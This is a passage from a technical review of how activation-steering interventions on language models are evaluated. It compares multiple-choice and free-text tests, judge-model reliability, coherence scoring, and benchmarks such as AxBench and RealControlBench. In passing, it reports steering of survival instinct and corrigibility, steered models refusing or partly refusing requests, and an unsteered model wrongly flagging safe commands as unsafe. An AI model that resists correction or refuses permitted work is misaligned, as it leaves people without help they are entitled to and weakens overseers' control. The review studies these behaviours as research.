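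$$s = \frac{\sum_\lambda \lambda\, m(\lambda)}{\sum_\lambda \lambda^2}.$$

With strengths of −1, 0 and 1 and propensities of −3, −1.5 and −1, steerability is $(3 - 1)/2 = 1$. The vector raises the propensity, as intended, but the other letter remains more likely at all three strengths. Steerability therefore measures a change in propensity, which may not change the answer.

When steerability was computed separately for each question, across 40 datasets and two models, it varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. In several datasets it was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning that the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction. Averages had hidden this problem, because if half the questions have a steerability of 3 and the other half −1, the average is still positive, at 1.

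Part of the variation came from the answer format. On a corrigibility dataset, for example, steering worked better when B was the corrigible answer. On other datasets, it worked better when the target answer was A. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", it also mattered which one was the target answer. This bias remained even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when building the vectors.

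Steerability seemed to depend more on the dataset than on the model. The rank correlation between steerability in Llama 2 7B and in Qwen 1.5 14B across datasets was 0.77. Vectors generalised fairly well to prompts with added instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, although they usually worked less well there. All of these tests used multiple-choice answers, which Tan and colleagues list as a limitation, so the vectors were unreliable even in the format used to build them.

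### The same question without its answer choices

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argue that an evaluation of steering should meet four requirements:

- It should test the model in an open-ended setting.
- It should take account of how probable the model's words were.
- Its scores should be comparable across behaviours.
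- It should compare the steered model with an unsteered baseline.

They base their argument for the open-ended setting on a single question. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat a system prompt telling it never to let users change it, added the corrigibility vector, and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model chose to authorise the change when the prompt included options A and B, but when the options were removed, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

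This is only one sampled response per format, so chance could explain the difference. Panickssery and colleagues also give a free-text example with the same question, model and steering strength, in which the steered model authorises the change, but they report no opposing system prompt for it. Perhaps the vector can produce corrigible text but is too weak to overcome a contrary instruction unless the prompt offers answer choices.

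In another example, the token probabilities showed a steering effect that the generated text did not. The system prompt encouraged long-term thinking, the steering vector encouraged short-term thinking, and the model had to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. The prompt ended with the start of an answer, "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the", and the model continued with "latter option", so steering appeared to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" had each had a probability of 0.39 as the next word, and "shorter" and "short" had another 0.16 between them, so a short-term answer was more likely than a long-term one. Without steering, none of the model's ten most likely tokens at that point favoured the short term. Sampling many responses would also have revealed the effect, but would have taken more computation.

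To measure such effects, Pres and colleagues had GPT-4 write two continuations for each of 50 prompts, a positive one showing the behaviour and a negative one showing its opposite. They measured how steering changed each continuation's rescaled log-likelihood and reported the two changes separately. The table covers the quarter of each group on which the unsteered model's preference for the behaviour was weakest. Inference-Time Intervention, a different method, steers selected attention heads towards truthfulness.

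| Steering | Rise in positive continuations | Fall in negative continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-Time Intervention, for truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Contrastive vector, against hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive vector, for corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive vector, for short-term rewards | −0.02 | 0.05 |

In the last row, both kinds of continuation became less likely. A single score for the gap between them would show an improvement of 0.03 and hide that the vector had made short-term answers less likely. This matters in practice because reducing toxicity may only require making toxic text less likely, but encouraging a behaviour requires making the positive text more likely.

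Pres and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't fully meet their requirement for an open-ended setting. GPT-4 wrote the continuations, and Llama 2 might never write anything like them.

### Why rankings can agree when transfer fails

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, reach the more encouraging conclusion that their findings carry over to open-ended generation. They compared four ways of calculating a steering vector for seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The mean difference, which Panickssery and colleagues use, was best for all seven behaviours on A/B questions. In free text, it was best for four and second to a vector from a trained classifier for the other three.

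That doesn't contradict Pres and colleagues, because a ranking shows which method works best and not how well it works. For refusal, the average probability of the target letter was 88% when Im and Li steered towards the behaviour with the mean difference and 23% when they steered away from it. In free text, the gap between adding and subtracting the vector was only 0.4 points on GPT-4's ten-point scale. The mean difference still ranked first, because the other three methods scored 0.08 or less. (The A/B test used the best of several strengths up to 3, while the free-text test used only 1 and −1, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable.)

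Im and Li also built new vectors from free-text answers for the free-text test, so their experiment doesn't test whether a vector built from A/B answers works in free text. It does show that the mean difference is often a good method in both formats.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, show that vectors built from free text can work very well. They used system prompts to make three newer models write responses with and without five behaviours, then built vectors from those responses. Steering at the best layer with a vector built from activations averaged over the whole response raised Gemma-2-9B's hallucination score from 0.28 to 1.00, the top of the scale. The same method barely raised Qwen3.5-9B's survival instinct score (0.39 to 0.45). A vector built from activations just before the response, under opposing system prompts, raised that score from 0.41 to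 0.99.

Vectors from only the last token of a response were the weakest overall. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, the last-token vector reached 0.39, while the vector averaged over the response reached 0.98. Im and Li built their free-text vectors from the last token, which may help explain why some of their effects were small.

A way of choosing which layer to steer also carries over from A/B questions to free text. Hundia and colleagues measured how well each layer separates the two sets of training activations along the steering vector. They then steered separately at each of the three layers with the clearest separation and kept the best result. This recovered a median of 97% of the improvement from the best layer overall on A/B questions, and 90 to 100% in free text. They also used the position of a steered answer's activation along the vector to predict whether the answer showed the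 behaviour. These predictions were almost perfect on A/B questions for three of the five behaviours, but unreliable in free text.

### Seven behaviours with the settings frozen

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tests whether steering that works on A/B questions preserves a model's other abilities and carries over to free text. It covers four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate rewards, and coordination with other AI systems.

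For each behaviour, Raj built vectors from one set of A/B questions and used a separate set to choose the layer. Raj then chose the steering strength that most increased the behaviour without lowering accuracy too much on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending for a passage). Raj set limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points on this drop. A strength was acceptable only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on every benchmark. If no strength qualified, Raj left the model unsteered.

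Raj then froze all the settings and tested them on new questions. The gains in behaviour held up, averaging 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the new ones. The limits on capability loss were harder to meet. The table covers 56 cases, one for each combination of model, behaviour and steering direction. The gain in behaviour alone held up in 23 of the 24 steered cases at the 1-point limit and 48 of the 55 at the 3-point limit.

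| Limit on accuracy loss | Cases with steering | Both gain and limit confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Noise may partly explain why so few settings survive the 1-point limit. If steering switched 5% of 1,500 answers between correct and incorrect, equally often in each direction, accuracy would not change. But the 95% interval would still extend to a loss of 1.1 points, so the setting would fail. Raj acknowledges that the strictest limit is sensitive to this noise.

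Three kinds of control tested whether any disturbance of similar size would have had the same effect:

- **Random directions** had the same length as the real vector.
- **Shuffled labels** used the same answer pairs, but with a random half or so of them reversed before averaging.
- **Matched disruption** used random directions, scaled to change the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did.

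In 109 settings, Raj compared the real steering vector with 20 directions from each of three kinds of control. The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124, while all three controls averaged close to zero. Shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat, and the real vector exceeded their 97.5th percentile in only 72.5% of settings. The controls give good evidence that the vectors' direction matters, but Raj ran them only on A/B questions.

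Raj tested free-text responses to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, using the settings chosen under the 3-point limit. GPT-5.6 Sol rated them from 0 to 4, with no information about which model produced each one or how it was steered.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

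Sycophancy was lowest when the sycophancy vector was subtracted, higher without steering, and highest when the vector was added. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it didn't increase them. Hallucination rose slightly whether Raj added or subtracted its vector. The differences for refusal and hallucination are small, and no one checked the judge's ratings against human ones.

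Raj reran any response that reached 2,056 tokens, this time with a limit of 4,096, and 12 still didn't finish. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven with the refusal vector subtracted (29% of responses in that condition) and five with the hallucination vector added (21%). Raj excluded these prompts and their matching responses before judging. This keeps the comparison paired, but the average scores leave out the cases where steering did the most obvious damage. An A/B test would miss these failures because it measures only one token.

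The capability tests can also miss effects on free text, because all three protected benchmarks are multiple choice. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, accuracy fell by an average of 10 points under the same 3-point settings. But each test used only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases.

### What could explain the gap?

The answer format is probably part of the explanation. A vector built at an answer letter may partly encode how to choose between listed options, and the letter biases that Tan and colleagues found are consistent with this. Even without steering, the letter a model ranks first often differs from the answer it writes. Raj's hallucination vectors are further evidence, because they worked on new questions but not on free text. They moved answers in the intended direction in seven of eight cases on A/B questions from TruthfulQA,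 none of which were used to build the vectors.

However, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) finds that the effect of steering depends mainly on the test setting. Some vectors had no effect on the dataset used to produce them but worked on a new one. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) similarly reports that transfer between tasks depends on how natural the steering is in the new task.

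Steering more tokens is another possible cause. An A/B question needs one steered prediction, while a long response needs hundreds, each based on text that steering has already affected. If steering had a 0.5% chance of derailing the text at each token, it would derail 0.5% of one-token answers but about 78% of 300-token responses. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) found that steering could control the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries. At high strengths, though, the summaries first contained made-up facts that suited the steering and then became repetitive.

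This could explain both the endless responses and the rise in hallucination in both directions, since damaged text may contain more false statements whatever the vector represents. Hundia and colleagues also warn that judges can mistake nonsense for hallucination, so they exclude settings that produce too many non-fluent responses. Steering free text with Raj's random directions would test the damage explanation. If they raised hallucination scores as much as the real vectors, general damage would be the likely cause. Exposure explains less about refusal, because a model's first few words often determine whether it refuses.

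The two formats may also measure different behaviours under the same name. In an A/B question about hallucination, the model either accepts or rejects a false claim. A judge scoring free text can penalise any invented detail, even when the response correctly rejects the claim. A free-text response can also refuse only in part. In one of Raj's examples, a steered model said it couldn't provide information on avoiding taxes, then listed several ways to reduce them. Sycophancy may transfer better because agreeing with the user means much the same thing in both formats.

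Studies can even define the same behaviour in opposite ways. Panickssery and colleagues' rubric for "survival instinct" gives the highest score to a model that accepts being shut down, while Raj counts answers that favour the model's continued operation. Comparing the two studies by name alone would reverse the result.

A more direct experiment would build one vector from A/B answers and another from free text, then test both vectors in both formats on the same model. Panickssery et al. and Raj tested A/B vectors in both formats, but Hundia et al. and Im & Li tested each vector only in the format that produced it. If the free-text vector worked in both formats and the A/B vector worked only on A/B questions, the main problem would be how researchers build the vectors. If each vector worked only in its own format, the two tests would probably measure different things.

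## What else must be scored when generated text is controlled?

Steered text can contain the intended feature and still be useless. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered a small Gemma model towards coffee and had it continue "The joys and challenges of traveling alone include". It wrote "coffee shops, museums, coffee shops, coffee shops" and repeated "coffee shops" to the end. Gentler steering produced a daydream about sitting in a coffee shop with a book, but a program that checks for the word "coffee" would pass both outputs.

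Bhalla and colleagues therefore measure coherence as well as the intervention success rate, which is the share of responses that contain the target word. Llama-3.1-8B rates coherence by whether the text is grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. The repeated coffee shops scored 2 and the daydream scored 6. The 210 prompts allow almost any topic, because a model steered towards unicorns couldn't sensibly mention them when answering a question with one right answer, such as an integral.

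The most successful steering methods were logit lens, which the researchers ran backwards to make "coffee" the dominant token, and tuned lens, a variant with a learned adjustment. When coherence stayed within one point of the unsteered average, the target word appeared in about 50% of responses with logit lens and 60% with tuned lens. Asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any steering method. Very strong steering often lost the topic as well as coherence. For example, one method steered toward coffee produced a long row of ones at the highest strength.

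Perplexity can be measured without a judge, but repetitive text can score well on it. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model gives each token, so lower values normally indicate more natural text. After twenty repetitions of "coffee", though, another "coffee" is easy to predict. If each token has a probability of 0.98, the perplexity is 1.02, far lower than the 10 of a text whose tokens average 0.1. Bhalla and colleagues found that perplexity didn't match coherence and gave it little weight. Their coherence ratings correlated well with those of people, from 0.71 for GPT-2 small's outputs to 0.94 for Llama 3 8B's.

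Coherence scores don't measure truth, however. In another coffee example, the steered model stated as a fun fact that the world's first coffee shop opened in Seattle in 1977. The response contains the target word and scored 7 for coherence, higher than the daydream.

### Three ratings and one score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, have a judge model give each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. The concept rating $c$ measures how well the response incorporates the target concept, the instruction rating $i$ how well it relates to the user's request, and the fluency rating $f$ how fluent it is. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

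$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. The table compares this with the ordinary arithmetic mean.

| Concept, instruction, fluency | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean can give the same score to a response that is acceptable on all three counts and to one that is on topic but unreadable. The harmonic mean prevents success on two counts from making up for complete failure on the third.

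AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each response's ratings before averaging over responses, and this order matters. Suppose half of a method's responses are fluent essays on the concept that ignore the request (2, 0, 2), and the other half are ordinary answers without the concept (0, 2, 2). Every response scores 0, so the method scores 0. Averaging each rating over all the responses first would give 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, even though no response both included the concept and answered the request.

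However, an unsteered model that answers the question well but never mentions the concept gets 0, and so does a model that writes gibberish. Readers therefore can't tell weak steering from excessive steering unless researchers also report the three ratings.

### Steering against prompting

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models. For each concept they took ten ordinary instructions, used five to choose the steering strength, and evaluated on the other five. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt that told Gemma to include the concept.

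| Method | What it changes | Mean score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along a direction trained to detect and produce the concept | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | Activations, along the average difference between texts with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along one labelled feature | 0.165 |
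| Linear probe | Activations, along a classifier's direction | 0.098 |

Stronger steering lowered the instruction rating for every method. In the earlier layers, it raised the concept rating only up to a point, after which that rating fell too. The linear probe was among the best methods at recognising whether a text contained a concept (an AUROC of 0.940) but nearly the worst at producing one, which shows that a method's detection score is a poor guide to how well it controls text.

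Later work got better results from sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the features were poorly labeled, so researchers were steering with a feature for one thing and scoring the text for another. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several of the sites, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

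The comparison with LoRA slightly favors feature steering. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many of AxBench's concepts. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, but its score comes from the original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and see its main use in research, where it can confirm what a feature does.

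### How judges misread steered text

Each of these scores depends on a judge model, and steering produces text unlike most of what judges normally rate. If a judge mistakes gibberish for hallucination, the scores can show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose that 10% of a model's responses contain hallucinations, and that steering turns 40% of responses into gibberish but has no other effect. If the judge labels half of the gibberish as hallucination, the measured hallucination rate will be $0.6 \times 10\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 26\%$. Subtracting the unsteered rate doesn't cancel the judge's errors, because the unsteered model produced no gibberish.

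Hundia and colleagues filter out such text by requiring a fluency rating of 1 or more for at least 29 of 32 responses. They also rate behaviours such as corrigibility from −5 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, so that a neutral response scores 0 and isn't mistaken for a mild case of the behaviour or its opposite.

Another solution is to give damaged text its own label. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), the judge's labels include over-steering. Its instructions give the example of a model steered to use emojis that fills its response with them and ignores the question. A judge limited to "yes" or "no" would have to call that a success or a failure to steer, and both would be misleading.

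Judges also misread readable text. When *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) steered a small model towards "evil", weak steering produced words such as "cold" and "sad", and the judge counted these responses as evil until the researchers revised its prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen found the opposite error, with the AxBench judge giving a concept rating of 0 to several responses on exactly the intended topic.

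The wording of a judge's instructions can affect what its score measures. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reproduces an AxBench-style prompt with the instruction to look for the concept "without regard for grammar or logical coherence". This is sensible when the judge rates the other qualities in separate calls, but the concept rating alone is a poor measure of success because a page that only repeats the word "coffee" could earn at least some credit.

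### How often do judges agree with people?

How often people agree with a model judge depends heavily on the quality being rated. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), human annotators checked Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of 100 steered texts and agreed with 99% of them for sentiment, 97% for topic and 89% for formality, but only 73% for fluency. The judge was therefore least reliable on fluency, the quality that is supposed to reveal damage from steering. These figures may be somewhat high, because the annotators saw each rating before marking whether they agreed, which makes it easy to accept a doubtful one.

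*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compared a judge's labels with a human annotator's. The judge sorted steered responses into normal, related to the target concept, and corrupted, and its labels matched the annotator's 94% of the time. The annotator agreed with 96% of its labels that the concept was present, but with only 84% of its "normal" labels. False refusals are usually easy to recognise, and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that GPT-4o matched human labels for them on 248 of 250 responses.

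People don't always agree with each other either. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes AxBench's own check, in which five people each rated 30 steered responses. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as another person did, but a correlation of that size leaves a lot of room for error on any one response.

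Average results from LLM judges are more dependable than their individual verdicts. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) used both GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model as judges, and the main method's improvement was almost the same under each, at 15.42% and 15.25%. But on individual comparisons, excluding ties, the judges agreed only 73% of the time, and rephrasing the instructions changed verdicts about as much as changing the judge. Two judges can also share a bias, so their agreement on the average doesn't prove that it is right.

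### Damage outside the steered response

Steering can also harm abilities that the target task doesn't require. Raj's limits on lost benchmark accuracy are one way to measure this, and replaying the sampling noise on unrelated sentences is another. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* plots degradation on several measures against how strongly the concept appears in the text, so readers can compare methods at the same level of success instead of at arbitrary steering strengths.

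Some side effects need their own test. A steering vector meant to make answers concise might also make a model refuse harmless requests, and neither a length count nor a mathematics test would detect this. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* therefore measures these false refusals separately and counts a partial refusal as half a refusal.

*Don't Lose Focus* offers an explanation for part of the damage. It studies steering that changes what attention heads look for in the earlier text. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Steering moved attention away from these important tokens, and stronger steering moved more of it. Preventing nearly all changes in attention protected the model's other abilities but also removed most of the steering effect. Removing only the parts of the steering vector that drew attention away from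 the important tokens reduced the loss of ability by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect.

### RealControlBench

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) scores control and task performance together. It covers following instructions, using tools, solving mathematics problems, shortening written reasoning, and recognising unsafe computer commands. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

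In the instruction tasks, the researchers run 100 questions with and without an added instruction, such as "Answer in lowercase". They build a steering vector from the activations just before the model starts to answer. They then ask 200 new questions without the instruction and add the vector. If the vector carries the instruction's effect, the model's answers should follow the instruction even though it isn't in the prompt.

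A program checks the constraint, then Qwen3-8B judges whether the response is coherent and answers the question adequately. A response counts as a success only if it passes both checks. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Best steering" is the highest rate that any steering method reached.

| Constraint | Qwen, no steering | Qwen, prompted | Qwen, best steering | Llama, best steering | Gemma, best steering |
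|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 0 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 82.5 | 89 |
| Exactly one sentence | 0 | 94 | 71 | 29 | 13 |
| No commas | 0 | 95 | 31 | 33 | 63.5 |
| Last sentence is a question | 16 | 94 | 15.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0 | 97.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Steering was nearly as good as prompting at producing lowercase text, but no method produced the fixed ending even once in any model. One likely reason is that steering applies the same vector to every token, which suits a rule that holds throughout a response, such as lowercase, better than one that requires three particular words at the right moment. This can't be the whole explanation, because a ban on commas also applies throughout, and steering enforced it much less well than lowercase.

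For question endings, Qwen did slightly better without steering than with any steering method. The steering figures are, if anything, too high, because Cai and colleagues chose the layer and strength using the same 200 questions on which they report results. Prompting had no such advantage but averaged 95.6% on Qwen, compared with 39.3% for the best steering method.

Inference-Time Intervention did no better on average than leaving Qwen unmodified. The method steers the 48 attention heads that best distinguish prompts with an added instruction from prompts without one. But an added instruction is so easy to detect that, for each constraint, more than 640 of Qwen's 1,152 heads did so perfectly on the 40 validation examples. A tie-breaking rule therefore decided which 48 were steered.

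### Good first decisions and poor follow-up

In the tool tasks, the model has to call a tool, ask for missing information, or explain that no available tool can do the job. Each example has one correct action, and the vector or prompt pushes towards that action. When the model shouldn't call a tool at first, a second turn supplies the missing information or tool, and the model should then make the call. It gets credit for the follow-up only if both steps are right.

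| Qwen3-8B | Correct first decision | Correct follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 32.00% | 13.00% |
| Prompting | 40.50% | 24.50% |
| PCA steering | 42.00% | 16.25% |

PCA steering, which uses the direction along which the activations vary most, beat prompting on first decisions by only 9 of 600 examples, well within the range of chance. It clearly lost on follow-up, by 33 of 400. The two scores don't cover the same examples, since those that call for a tool immediately have no second turn. Still, the steering vector itself may explain much of the gap, because it stays active in the second turn and presumably keeps pushing the model to ask a question the user has just answered.

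In longer conversations, where a program executes the tool calls, the best steering method beat prompting on all three models, but success was rare with both. Success rates were 10.5% with steering and 9.5% with prompting for Qwen, and 7.0% with steering and 4.7% with prompting for Llama. Gemma completed seven of 600 conversations with the best steering methods and six with prompting.

Shortening written reasoning is the clearest example of why controlled text needs a second score. The mean-difference vector made Llama's solutions 19.3% shorter, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 30.6%. Asking the model to be brief shortened them by 29.6%, and accuracy fell only to 47.2%.

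Gains in mathematics were less consistent. LAT, a related method that uses differences between pairs of activations, raised Qwen's score on the AIME competition from 10.0% to 26.7%, or from three to eight problems out of 30. The same vector made no difference on another competition, AMC.

### What programs, judges and task outcomes can verify

A program can verify an exactly defined property, and it applies the same rule to every response. As in IFEval, it can count sentences or look for commas, but it can't tell whether a one-sentence answer is any good. Cai and colleagues therefore add a judge, which can recognise a missing or incoherent answer but can also make the errors described above. Their judge, Qwen3-8B, has the further weakness of rating its own responses along with those of the other models. Neither check would necessarily catch the coffee shop in Seattle, because that requires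 knowledge of the subject or a source to compare with.

A benchmark can check whether the model completed the task. If the user wanted a file copied, the benchmark can check that the copy exists, however the model phrased its reply. This works only when the task has a definite end state, which an essay or a poem lacks. Evaluators can check an essay's facts or ask readers to use it for something, but these tests measure only part of what makes an essay good.

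An outcome score also needs to be compared with a trivial baseline. In the test on unsafe commands, LAT raised Qwen's accuracy from 37.2% to 48.3%, while a more detailed prompt raised it to 46.9%. But 187 of the 288 commands were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 64.9%. The unsteered model called far too many commands unsafe, so a vector that just made it say "safe" more often could have raised its accuracy without improving its judgement.
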